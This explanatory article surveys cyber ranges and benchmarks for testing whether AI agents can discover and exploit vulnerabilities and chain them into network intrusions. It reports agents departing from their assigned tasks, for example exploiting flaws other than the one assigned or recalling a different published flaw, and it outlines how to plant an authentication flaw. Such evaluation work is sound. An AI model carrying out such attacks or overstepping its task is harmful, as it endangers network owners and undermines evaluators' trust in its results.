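# Cyber Ranges with Unknown Networks and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities: Testing Whether AI Models Can Turn Discovery into Attack

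## What a cyber range is, and the vocabulary of an attack

A cyber range is an isolated network of real or virtual machines on which people or programs can carry out attacks while others watch in safety. The name comes from the shooting range. Davis and Magrath (2013), in *A Survey of Cyber Ranges and Testbeds*, give two reasons not to practise on a live network: an attack may damage its services, and nobody controls it well enough to repeat a test under the same conditions. The law is a third reason. *Cyber Ranges*, a one-page guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes ranges as a safe and legal environment for gaining hands-on skill.

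For most of their history, cyber ranges served to train people. More recently, government institutes, companies and universities have begun using them to test whether an AI model can break into a network it has never seen, by finding flaws that nobody has described and combining them into a complete intrusion. A simpler test is to give the model some source code and ask it to find a bug. How much we can learn from the simpler test depends on the steps between finding a flaw and using it in an attack, and describing those steps requires some vocabulary.

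### A fictional company, and the words for attacking it

A fictional company that takes orders online has a network of 20 hosts in three network zones. A host is any machine, real or virtual, with an address on the network. A network zone is a group of hosts behind a common boundary, where a firewall or router lets some connections through and blocks the rest.

- The public zone has 4 hosts. One of them is the web shop, which anyone outside can reach.
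- The service zone has 12 hosts. One is a login gateway that the company wrote for itself, and another runs the orders service.
- The data zone has 4 hosts, including the database that holds the orders.

The shop can talk to the gateway, the gateway passes requests from logged-in users to the orders service, and the orders service can talk to the database. Nobody outside can connect to the database directly. The builders of the test have put a marker there, a random string that no one could guess, and an attacker who starts with only the shop's address has to read it. The builders have prepared a route of four steps:

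1. From the public shop, reach the login gateway.
2. Use a flaw that the builders put into the gateway to obtain an ordinary account.
3. With that account, use a second such flaw, in the orders service, to take control of the service.
4. Use the credential that the orders service stores for its own work to read the marker in the database.

Sixteen of the 20 hosts play no part in this route, which is a normal proportion. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight ranges of 15 to 23 hosts, with only three to six involved in the attack in each.

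The flaws in steps 2 and 3 are vulnerabilities. *Vulnerability*, an entry in the glossary of the US standards agency NIST, collects more than a dozen definitions from official documents. Most cover weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in software, so a help desk that resets passwords for any caller also has a vulnerability. One covers only a "known weakness", which would exclude the unknown flaws that matter most here, so the wider sense is more useful. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* defines an exploit as a tool, usually software, that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system. Someone can know exactly where a flaw is and still have no working exploit for it.

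A misconfiguration is a weakness in how someone set up a system, rather than a mistake in the program itself. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports an unintended one in Zero Energy, a range built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which is a government body that tests AI models. A misconfigured router let the attacking models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they reached protected services without first taking over the outer hosts.

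A credential is something that proves a caller's identity to a machine, such as a password, key or token. Step 4 of the example needs no flaw in the database, because the database is working correctly when it answers a caller with a valid credential. In Zero Energy, the objective was itself a credential, the stored hash (a scrambled form) of an administrator's password.

A foothold is the first machine or account that an attacker controls inside a network. In the example, it is the account from step 2, an ordinary account with few privileges (permissions to do things on a system). Privilege escalation means gaining stronger privileges, typically going from an ordinary user's to an administrator's. Liu and colleagues score the two levels separately by checking each host for markers in a place that ordinary accounts can use and, for the harder tasks, in a place reserved for the administrator.

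Lateral movement is going from one controlled machine or account to another. *Lateral Movement*, an entry in a reference work by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, says that attackers may bring their own remote-access tools or use legitimate credentials with the network's ordinary tools, as in step 4, and that the second method may be stealthier.

Lateral movement is one of 14 categories into which MITRE sorts attackers' actions, from reconnaissance to impact. Most tests of AI models use fewer, broader categories. Liu and colleagues, for example, distinguish reconnaissance, the attack on the public web application, "post-exploitation" (everything after the foothold) and the final report. Steps form a chain when each one supplies the access or information that the next one needs.

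### Agents, scaffolds and budgets

A language model by itself only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, which is software that runs the commands the model writes, returns the output, keeps some record of previous steps and gives the model another turn. The model and scaffold together make an agent. A typical example is the agent used in the original evaluation on The Last Ones, an AISI range that imitates a corporate network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it as a standard "ReAct" agent, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, with access to the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing.

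The choice of scaffold can affect the result. Liu and colleagues ran four of their six models in the recommended scaffold (GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, for instance) and the other two in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes for its own models. The scores therefore measure each model together with its scaffold, so they are not a ranking of the models alone.

The budget is the limit on one run. Testers may set it in money, hours, steps or tokens, which are the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that models read and write. Runs on The Last Ones had budgets of up to 100 million tokens, more than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold condensed the earlier history as the run went on. Liu and colleagues allowed 150 steps for attacks on a web application and 500 for attacks on a network, with a two-hour limit on either. Help Net Security reports that on Zero Energy, the median run took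 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. These figures show that two hours can be a tight limit, and that a failed run is only evidence of failure within its budget. Because the ranges differ, they don't show what more time would have done for the models Liu and colleagues tested.

### Simulated and emulated networks

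The two main ways to build a range are simulation and emulation. In a simulation, the network is an abstract model. Each host is an entry in a program's memory, and an attack is a rule that changes the entry from "safe" to "compromised". In an emulation, real operating systems and services run on dedicated hardware, now mostly as virtual machines, and software arranges them into the network the test requires.

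Simulations are fast and need little computing power. This matters a great deal for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error over a huge number of attempts. Drašar, Ruman and colleagues, in *The Road Towards Autonomous Cybersecurity Agents*, consider so many repetitions infeasible on real networks, or even on reasonably complex virtual ones. But simulations leave out detail. In Yawning Titan, the most abstract of the four simulators they compare, the attacker does little more than pick a target and decide whether to use up a "zero-day" on it, which in that program is an attack that always succeeds. Microsoft's CyberBattleSim is more detailed, but its agent also chooses from a limited menu of targets and actions.

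An agent cannot discover an unknown vulnerability in a simulation like that. The programmer has already written down every weakness, so the agent can learn at most when to use each one. To find a flaw in the example's login gateway, an agent needs to send requests to an actual gateway that misbehaves for reasons nobody has listed. Tests of discovery therefore need emulation. Some projects combine simulation and emulation. With CybORG, another of the simulators that Drašar and colleagues examine, agents train in a simulation and are then evaluated on an emulated network.

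The terms are easy to confuse because people also say "simulated" when they mean that the company is imaginary. AISI describes its ranges as simulated networks of hosts, services and vulnerabilities. But Zero Energy ran real Windows systems, so it is an emulation by Davis and Magrath's definitions.

The largest problem with emulation is cost. The National Cyber Range, an American military project, had an estimated price of $130 million. Virtual machines reduce the cost, but they compete for the resources of the computer they share. In 2013 Davis and Magrath considered ten virtual machines per physical machine a reasonable compromise. Virtualisation can also force changes to the network under test. AISI switched off a group of Windows protections in Zero Energy, including one that guards stored credentials, because they worked badly with virtual machines running inside other virtual machines.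 The objective in that range was a credential, so this may well have affected the results.

### From training people to testing models

Ranges grew out of military training. The Cyber Defence Exercise, which the US National Security Agency has run for military academies since 2001, set the pattern. A blue team of students repairs and defends a badly configured network and must keep its mail and web servers running, a red team attacks it, and a white team writes the scenario and referees. In 2002 the US Air Force used its own range for an exercise called Black Demon. DETER, a public research testbed, started in 2004 in response to security tools that did well in small trials and then failed in real networks. The National Cyber Range was announced in 2008. A Defense Department range in Virginia has operated since 2009, and *Cyber Workforce Development* describes it as a place to exercise "cyber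 warriors" and train network defenders.

Davis and Magrath surveyed about 30 ranges and testbeds in 2013 and found that training was still the main use. They also found that emulation had become more common relative to simulation as hardware became cheaper and real attack tools became easy to obtain.

Ranges for AI evaluation use the same technology as earlier ranges, but with AI models as operators. In December 2025 Hack The Box, a company known for training security staff, opened a range where AI agents and human operators face the same targets, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). In a contest the company had held that April, AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy puzzles but fell far behind humans on the last, multi-step ones. (These are the company's own figures, and the models are now well out of date.) AISI's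 ranges came out of the same tradition, with the large difference that the model always attacks, and as of July 2026 AISI said that its ranges lacked active defenders.

Testing models also takes more repetition than training people. The same agent can do well in one run and badly in the next, so Liu and colleagues gave each agent three attempts and The Last Ones used five runs. Someone has to restore the network to its original state for each run. A verifier replaces the white team. This is a program that checks the evidence in the range to determine whether the agent achieved what it reports.

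### Three kinds of test

Besides ranges, testers use two simpler formats. Capture-the-flag puzzles come from hacking competitions, and the solver must find and submit a secret string, called the flag, hidden in a small target. Code-audit benchmarks focus on the software itself.

| | What the model receives | What it must produce | How testers judge success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | A small target, such as a file or a single service, and the knowledge that it hides a flag | The flag | Compare the string with the right answer |
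| Code-audit benchmark | Source code, sometimes with a description of the flaw | A report, an input that triggers the flaw, an exploit or a patch | Run the input, exploit or patch against the software, or compare the report with a known flaw |
| Cyber range | A starting point in a network and an objective, sometimes with hints | Access: control of certain hosts, or data from them | A verifier looks for evidence in the range |

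The amount of information the model receives can vary widely within one format. Liu and colleagues run their network attacks at three levels. At the hardest level, the agent gets only a single address. The middle level adds the topology, meaning which machines exist and how they connect, and the easiest level also adds details of the weaknesses. Scoring can also be finer than pass or fail. The Last Ones has 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones, and an agent earns credit for each milestone it reaches.

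Evaluators often use several formats together, since a model may do better on one than on another. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, a company that tests the offensive skills of AI models, reports on short isolated challenges, complete attack workflows, and the search for zero-days (roughly, unknown vulnerabilities) in real software and hardware. The model solved 20 of the 22 isolated challenges at least once and had an average success rate of 59% on the workflows. The gap between these figures is hard to interpret because only the second reflects how often the model succeeded.

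The ordering company could supply material for all three. For a capture-the-flag puzzle, the builders would move the login gateway to a separate machine and hide a flag behind the login. For a code-audit benchmark, they would provide the gateway's source code and ask for the flaw. Both tasks reveal from the start that the gateway exists and has a flaw. In the range, the model starts with the address of a shop. It has to find the gateway, identify it as a possible weak point, and break it without seeing the code. It then has to work out what an ordinary customer account could be used for in a network where 16 of the 20 hosts are dead ends.

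## What benchmarks of vulnerability finding in code measure

To turn the ordering company's login gateway into a code-audit task, the builders have to decide how much code the agent receives, what hint it gets about the flaw, what it has to produce, and how a program can check the answer. Existing benchmarks differ mainly in these choices, which also determine how much we can infer about a real attack from a high score.

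### Reproducing a known flaw

The developers of several leading models, including Claude, Kimi and GLM, report results on a benchmark called CyberGym. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) draws its 1,507 tasks from past vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects, such as OpenSSL and FFmpeg. The vulnerabilities came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds huge numbers of random inputs to programs (a technique called fuzzing) and saves any input that makes one fail. The researchers reran each saved input on different versions of the code to find the exact change that fixed the flaw. This gave them a copy of the program from just before the fix, a copy from just after it, and an input that triggers the flaw. They then used GPT-4.1 to rewrite the developers' notes on each fix as a description of the flaw, with a median length of 24 words.

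In the main version of the task, the agent receives this description and the code from before the fix. The median codebase has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines. The agent has to write a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. The input is tested on copies of the program from before and after the fix. Both contain a sanitizer, extra code that crashes the program when it misuses memory. The agent passes if its input crashes the copy from before the fix but not the one from after it.

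One task involves an image-processing program that fails to check the length of one part of an image file. An agent running GPT-4.1 searched the code for the function named in the description, found a sample image of the right format among the project's test files, and wrote a tiny image with that part cut short. The first attempt had no effect, but the program crashed after the agent added one byte. Early successes came mostly on tasks like this one, where a very short input was enough. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 55% of the tasks whose reference input was under 10 bytes, but only about 10 to 15% of those whose reference input was over 100 bytes.

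GPT-4.1 reproduced more of the flaws when it was given more information about them. It reproduced 3.5% with the code alone, 9.4% with the description added, 13.1% with a record of the original crash as well, and 17.1% when it was also given the fix.

The best results in the original paper were 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 on the full set and 22.0% for GPT-5 on a random subset of 300 tasks. When agents failed, they had often spent all their steps on unproductive attempts, asked the user for information that was in the code, or printed files so large that they filled their context windows.

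Scores are now above 80%. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives OpenAI's June 2026 figures of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber (a version of GPT-5.5 for security work), 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) measured 85.3% for Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3. Some of the improvement since the original paper may come from looser limits on the agents. The first agents had at most 100 steps per task, while GLM-5.3 had four hours and no step limit.

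CyberGym's check is easy to run and objective, but it cannot identify which flaw caused a crash. The two copies of the program may differ by more than one fix, so an input that triggers another repaired flaw will also pass. In one task, the intended flaw was in the code that reads a certain kind of table in a font file. GLM-5.3's input had no such table and crashed a different part of the font reader, which the developers had also repaired. When Ding and Wu counted only inputs that hit the intended flaw, the score fell from 85.3% to 78.8%. Another language model made the harder judgements about which flaw an input had hit, and nobody has validated them independently, so the size of the correction is uncertain.

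Ding and Wu also found that in 338 tasks (22.4%), the materials contradict each other. In 110 of these, the description and the fix both concern a different flaw from the one in the recorded crash. In 205, the supposedly fixed program still contains a flaw that matches the description, so an input that fits the description can crash both the original and the fixed program and be marked as a failure. Scoring errors therefore include both wrong passes and wrong failures. GLM-5.3 passed 90.0% of the tasks in which the audit found no contradiction.

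This leaves CyberGym little room to separate strong models. Other benchmarks have the same problem. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview, which hid a large difference in the models' ability to develop exploits.

### Finding a flaw without a description

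Reproduction is easier than discovery because the agent already knows that a flaw exists and roughly where it is. *ZeroDayBench* tests whether agents can find and patch 22 novel critical vulnerabilities in open-source code. None of the three models tested, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1, could solve the tasks on its own. All three are now several generations old, so this result is a poor guide to current models.

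GPT-5, an even older model, had already found zero-days when Wang, Shi and colleagues ran it on the latest versions of 431 projects with no description of any flaw. It caused 56 crashes. After people checked these and removed duplicates, 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities remained. But any flaw in any project counted as a success in that experiment. Finding a particular critical flaw in a particular program is much harder, and an attacker trying to enter a specific company's network faces a problem closer to that.

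Requiring a patch also affects what the score means. A sanitizer can detect a crash automatically, but a good patch has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else, and projects differ widely in how they test for that. A model that finds the flaw but repairs it badly may fail the task, even though an attacker would only need to find the flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) describes a larger benchmark of this type, with 920 tasks in which the agent has to find a vulnerability, write an input that triggers it, and patch it.

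### From a flaw to a working exploit

A crash is rarely useful to an attacker who wants to get into a network. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has 898 tasks that begin where CyberGym's end. The agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has to turn that input into an exploit that runs code with privileges the attacker shouldn't have.

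The tasks consist of 520 on ordinary programs (most of them from CyberGym's own collection), 185 on V8 (the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser) and 193 on the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The researchers had to rebuild the ordinary programs without sanitizers, which stop a program at the first memory error and so prevent any further exploitation.

To succeed, an agent must submit a random flag that only code with the higher privileges can read, and an AI judge must then confirm from the record of the run that the exploit used the intended flaw. The researchers compared two such judges with human experts on 58 runs. One agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

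With a two-hour limit and the usual defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%), GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%) and GPT-5.4 on 54. None of the other four models succeeded on more than 15. The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with standard defences switched on, such as placing parts of the program at random locations in memory. Mythos Preview's total dropped to 45 and GPT-5.5's to 21.

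In one of its successes, GPT-5.4 started from a five-line script that crashed a developers' version of V8 but caused only a harmless error in the normal version. The model found a variant that read memory it should not have reached, extended this until it could read any memory the program used, and then got the program to run a helper that printed the flag. The attack no longer worked with the defences back on.

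Scores have risen since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of that model in September 2026, lists the following ExploitGym results:

- GPT-6 Astra: 42.4%
- Claude Fable 5.1: 30.4%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 30.3%
- Claude Opus 5: 22.0%

These figures were not all measured under the same conditions. OpenAI ran its own two models without the benchmark's six-hour limit, although it says this made little difference. The figure for Fable 5.1 comes from Mythos, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. Settings can change a result considerably. OpenAI's June figure for GPT-5.5 was 25.95%, about twice the same model's score in the original paper.

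### What these tests remove from an attack

All of these benchmarks give the agent the right code at the start, so it never has to search for a target, whereas an attacker would have to search for the ordering company's gateway. Skipping that search could make a large difference, since a 24-word description almost tripled GPT-4.1's success rate within a single codebase.

Having the source code is another advantage. The company wrote the gateway for its own use, so an outsider can only send it requests and study the replies. But much of the software that companies run is open source, and an attacker can download it as easily as a tester can. For a flaw in OpenSSL, supplying the code gives the tester no advantage over a real attacker. Open-source fixes can even help attackers, because comparing the code before and after a fix reveals where the flaw was, and some targets will not have installed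 the fix yet.

Attackers can sometimes analyze closed-source software too, if they can get a compiled copy. In SRE-Bench, a model has to work out the logic of a compiled program without its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9%. But an attacker can't analyze the gateway this way, since they have neither its source code nor a compiled copy. Even with open-source software, the attacker has to find out which program and version the target runs, and whether the company's configuration makes the flaw reachable.

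These tests largely leave out logins. CyberGym's programs take an input file directly from the agent, with no account or session in between. The automatic check also limits which flaws can appear. It relies on sanitizers, which detect misuse of memory. A gateway that gives the wrong person access to an account may use memory correctly and not crash, so the check would miss the flaw. Wang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and list logic flaws, cryptographic weaknesses and web applications as future work.

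Real attackers also have to decide which bug is worth pursuing. CyberGym's main task and ExploitGym both assign the agent a bug, but agents in ExploitGym did not always stick to it. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 90 of them through a different flaw from the one assigned. Usually it had noticed a more useful flaw nearby, but occasionally it concluded that the assigned flaw was hopeless and searched for another. The scoring counts all 90 as failures, which makes sense for comparing models on equal tasks, but these exploits would still be useful to an attacker. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, often gave up early because they judged the assigned flaw unexploitable.

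Finally, the tests end before the agent has to use the access it has gained. An ExploitGym run ends once the agent submits the flag and the judge accepts the exploit. A test that ended the same way at the ordering company's gateway would leave out steps 3 and 4 of the route.

### The argument that discovery is the bottleneck

There is still a case for treating code-audit scores as a good guide to attack capability. It has four premises:

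1. Breaking into a network requires a flaw that the defenders don't know about or haven't fixed.
2. Finding such flaws is the scarce skill.
3. Once someone has found a flaw, turning it into an exploit is mostly a matter of applying known techniques.
4. Once an exploit works, the rest of the intrusion uses standard tools and methods that models have already learned.

If all four are true, a model that is good at finding bugs is already close to being a capable attacker, and testing it on an expensive range adds little information. Two figures that Wang, Shi and colleagues cite from earlier research give this argument some support. Fuzzing tools take a median of 324 days to reveal a vulnerability in OSS-Fuzz projects, while human experts take about five hours to reproduce a known one from a public report.

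OpenAI does not rely on this argument in its own safety framework. *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model reaches OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected systems without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a complete new attack on a well-protected target from a general goal. The second condition would be unnecessary if the ability to find and exploit flaws automatically led to complete attacks.

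An intrusion often doesn't need an undiscovered flaw. *Cochise* (2026) reports a test on a network of Windows machines with common weaknesses, similar to a small or medium-sized company's badly maintained network. Two frontier models, each with a very simple scaffold, took complete control of the network in three of five runs. For targets like this, the kind of discovery that CyberGym and ZeroDayBench test isn't a bottleneck. An attacker is more likely to need an undiscovered flaw against a well-maintained network, though even there a stolen password may be enough.

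The ability to find flaws is becoming less scarce, as GPT-5's 22 discoveries suggest. If this continues, discovery will stop being the bottleneck, and tests of bug finding will be less useful for judging who can carry out an attack. But discovery in real systems is far from solved. On FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, Irregular measured success rates for GPT-6 Astra of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones, 39% on hard ones and zero on the hardest. These challenges can require both finding a flaw and exploiting it, so the failures can't all be attributed to discovery.

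**Can models that find flaws also exploit them?** We can compare the same models on both benchmarks. OpenAI reported the figures for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) compiles those for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 25.95% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | 39.5% |
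| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 25% in two hours, 35% in six |

All three models reproduce more than 80% of the flaws they are asked about, but none exploits more than 40%. The specialised version of GPT-5.5 gained less than 4 points on CyberGym and more than 13 on ExploitGym, so the two abilities can improve at different rates. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes a similar pattern on ExploitBench, a benchmark that divides exploit development into stages. The model it examines got no further than reproducing flaws until it was trained specifically on exploitation, after which it reached the next stage but still did not gain full control of a target.

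The gap somewhat overstates the difficulty, because ExploitGym includes browser and kernel tasks that CyberGym lacks, and some of the flaws in its tasks may be impossible to exploit. The most common type of crash in CyberGym, with 458 tasks, occurs when a program reads past the end of a block of memory. This can leak data or stop the program, but it usually isn't enough on its own to let an attacker run code. A defender of the argument can also point to the 90 flags that GPT-5.5 captured through other flaws. Better discovery can make up for weaker exploitation, because an attacker doesn't have to exploit any particular bug and a model that finds many can pick the easiest. This seems the best point in the argument's favour, although it helps less when the target exposes only one or two services.

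The results on Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range, are mixed on whether the rest of an intrusion follows from a working exploit. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 83.6% on CyberGym, did not complete the range in any attempt, so a high score on reproducing flaws was not enough to complete it. However, GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 of its uninterrupted runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12. The later steps may no longer be much of an obstacle for these newer models, at least in a network without active defenders. The unintended misconfiguration in the range also gave them a head start, although they had no login credentials. AISI notes that a real attacker would still have to gain initial access and avoid detection.

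## What counts as a zero-day in a test, and how one is planted

Researchers often describe the flaws in their tests as zero-days, but they use the word in different ways. A test can only include a flaw on purpose if somebody already knows about it, so what matters is who doesn't. Four meanings are common:

- The vendor doesn't know about the flaw. Nobody has published a description, and the developers have no fix. Security professionals normally use the word this way.
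- The model's training data doesn't include the flaw. It may be public, but the description, the fix and any discussion of them appeared too late for the model to learn from them.
- The prompt doesn't mention the flaw. The agent gets no hint, although the model may have read about the flaw during training.
- The builders of the test don't know about the flaw. It was in the software already, and no answer key lists it.

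A flaw can be a zero-day in one sense and not in another. The flaw in the ordering company's gateway is missing from both the prompt and the training data, but the builders know where it is. The vendor already knows about a flaw it announced this morning, but no existing model has been trained on that announcement.

What should count as a zero-day depends on what is being tested. Testing whether a model meets the zero-day condition for OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk requires flaws unknown to vendors. OpenAI says that in expert-led tests, GPT-6 Astra found such flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Testing whether a model can search an unfamiliar application requires only that neither the prompt nor the training data reveal the flaw.

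### The HPTSA study

*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026) describes HPTSA, a system in which several agents attack a website together. A planning agent explores the site and decides what to try and where. A manager then passes the work to six specialised agents. These include one for SQL injection, where an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary input field, and one for cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets the site to run a script in other visitors' browsers.

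The researchers tested HPTSA on 14 vulnerabilities in open-source web software, using a version of GPT-4 from January 2024. HPTSA exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities in at least one of five attempts and succeeded in 18% of all attempts, at about $24 per success. Two standard security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, exploited none. GPT-4 is now very old, so these results matter less here than the use of "zero-day" in the paper's title.

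The vendors already knew about all 14 flaws, which had entries dated between February and May 2024 in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Most security professionals would call them one-days. Zhu and colleagues define a zero-day as a flaw unknown to whoever deployed the system, which is a much weaker condition than being unknown to the vendor. Under their definition, a flaw that has been public for a year is still a zero-day for a company that doesn't follow security news.

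The flaws were probably missing from GPT-4's training data, because the researchers only chose ones published after its stated knowledge cutoff. Some may still have been in the data, since developers sometimes discuss or fix a flaw in public before it gets a CVE entry. Only the particular flaws were new. GPT-4 had surely read a great deal about SQL injection, and most of the specialised agents received a handful of documents about their kind of attack. Without those documents, the success rate per run fell by about half. This doesn't make the test unrealistic, since most real zero-days are also new examples of familiar mistakes.

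The researchers later repeated the test with o3, a newer reasoning model, but they don't discuss whether o3's training data covers the 14 flaws. The model exploited 36% of them within five attempts, slightly fewer than GPT-4, so there is no sign that prior knowledge of the flaws helped. But in 30% of its attempts, o3 copied commands from the supplied documents without adapting them to the website, which could have hidden any advantage from that knowledge.

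The prompts left out the descriptions of the flaws, and the researchers checked by hand that the agents hadn't looked the flaws up with a search engine. The prompts did include some help for each task, such as a user account where the attack required one. Leaving out the descriptions made the task much harder. A simpler single agent given the descriptions and the vulnerable endpoints (the addresses within a web application that accept requests) did about 1.8 times as well as HPTSA over five attempts. Without this information, the same agent did half as well as HPTSA.

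The builders knew about the flaws they were testing, since Zhu and colleagues only included ones they could exploit themselves. But in one run on a content-management system called flusity-CMS, an agent exploited a cross-site scripting flaw that was not the one on their list.

So the title is accurate in two of the four senses. The study is reasonable evidence that agents in 2024 could sometimes search a website and find a flaw without a description of it. It is weaker evidence about flaws that nobody has found yet, because somebody had already found every flaw on the list, and those that remain in well-examined software may be harder to find.

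### What a model may remember

Researchers call it contamination when test material gets into a model's training data. The model's score then partly measures memory. The results on ExploitBench, the benchmark that divides exploit development into stages, show why contamination matters.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests one-days by design, using 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine. For each one, the agent receives the vulnerable code, a short description and the fix, but no input that triggers the flaw. The 16 capabilities it tests range from running the faulty lines of code, through crashing the program and gaining control over parts of its memory, to running any code the attacker wants.

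When the benchmark appeared in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached the last stage on 18 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 was the only publicly available model to reach it, on one flaw and only in OpenAI's own scaffold. By September, OpenAI had reported scores of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if the agent runs arbitrary code in any of five attempts, and partial credit otherwise. Astra therefore ran arbitrary code at least once in each of the 41 tasks.

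OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that contamination may have inflated this result. In one task, Astra failed to build a working exploit from the flaw it was assigned, then recalled a different published flaw in V8 and used it to run its code. Training data can therefore help even when a model doesn't remember the assigned flaw, because any other published flaw in the same old version of the software may work instead.

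This is a problem for every test that uses a fixed version of real software. Lee and Brumley froze V8 and everything it depends on so that an exploit that works today will still work when someone repeats the test in a year. But researchers keep finding and publishing flaws in old versions, and newer models learn about them, so the same test gets easier over time.

The benchmark itself can also leak. Anthropic says that the 41 flaws came from the V8 Exploit Tracker, so they had already been catalogued. Lee and Brumley then published their code and the transcripts of runs by public models. The ExploitBench results page carries a request that nobody train a model on the targets or transcripts and then present it as independently tested, and that developers disclose any earlier exposure. The request is sensible, but it relies on developers noticing the material in the data they collect.

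To check how much Astra's score depended on memory, OpenAI built a second set of 20 high-severity V8 vulnerabilities, all published after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On this set, Astra's success rate was 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 5.5%. The company attributes Sol's low score to the benchmark's limit of 300 turns and says Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

It is tempting to attribute the whole drop from 100% to 39% to contamination, but the two tests differ in other ways:

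- The original score gives full credit for one success in five attempts. The newer one seems to be an average over repeated runs, because a single pass or fail on each of 20 flaws would give a multiple of 5%.
- The original test uses V8 on its own. In the newer one, agents also have to run code in official releases of Chrome for Linux.
- In the newer test, an agent has to exploit the specified flaw, and OpenAI says that some of the 20 may not allow arbitrary code execution at all.

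All these differences make the newer test harder, so the 61-point gap is probably an upper limit on the effect of contamination. A better estimate would need flaws of similar difficulty from before and after the cutoff, with the same targets and scoring. Even so, 39% on flaws that Astra had never read about is a strong result, since the best model in May succeeded on fewer than half of the older ones.

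The newer set only guarantees that its flaws are missing from the training data. The vendor had already published them, the agent was told which one to exploit, and the builders knew them all. But during the test, Astra also discovered two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported, which were zero-days in all four senses, and used them in its attack.

### The web applications in AgentCyberRange

The agent doesn't have to search for a target in ExploitBench either, but it does in AgentCyberRange, which Liu and colleagues at Fudan University released in June 2026. One of AgentCyberRange's two tracks contains the eight networks mentioned earlier. The other contains 15 real web applications, including WordPress, the forum software phpBB, and ComfyUI, a program for building AI image-generation workflows.

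The 15 applications contain 110 listed vulnerabilities of 17 kinds. The most common is SQL injection, with 19 cases, and others include ways around a login and failures to stop one user from seeing another's data. By origin, there are:

- 18 zero-days, spread over six of the applications
- 56 one-days
- 36 seeded vulnerabilities, which the researchers call "synthetic"

At the hardest level, the agent receives only the application's address. It has to explore the site, find flaws, and submit a working attack for each one. Each attack must have a visible effect, such as reading a random value that the builders hid in the database. A verifier checks that the attack used a listed endpoint.

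The researchers told the developers about each of the 18 zero-days before adding it to the test, so "zero-day" here means that the public didn't know about the flaw. The one-days are a weaker test of discovery, because a model may have been trained on descriptions of them. The seeded flaws had never existed outside the test, so no model in the first runs could have seen them in training.

### How to plant a flaw

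Most seeded flaws start from software that works correctly. Suppose the ordering company's gateway accepts two kinds of code. Customers with an account receive login codes, and guests receive tracking codes, which only let them see the progress of their order. The builders could plant a flaw in five steps.

1. **Choose a safe function.** The gateway has a function that reads a code and checks which kind it is.
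2. **Remove one check.** The builders delete that comparison. The gateway now accepts a tracking code as a login code and gives a guest an ordinary account.
3. **Place the flaw behind ordinary use.** Nothing on the shop's front page reveals it. An attacker has to place an order, receive a tracking code, follow the link to the gateway and try the code somewhere it doesn't belong.
4. **Confirm that an outsider can find it.** Someone who hasn't seen the gateway's source code tries to discover the flaw using only the responses from the shop and gateway.
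5. **Confirm that normal behaviour survives.** Guests can still track their orders, customers can still log in, and the gateway still rejects invented codes.

Liu and colleagues planted a flaw in WordPress in much the same way. They removed the filter that restricts a function to reading content from one folder. To find the flaw, an agent has to get into the administration area, locate the function, and test whether it will also read files outside that folder.

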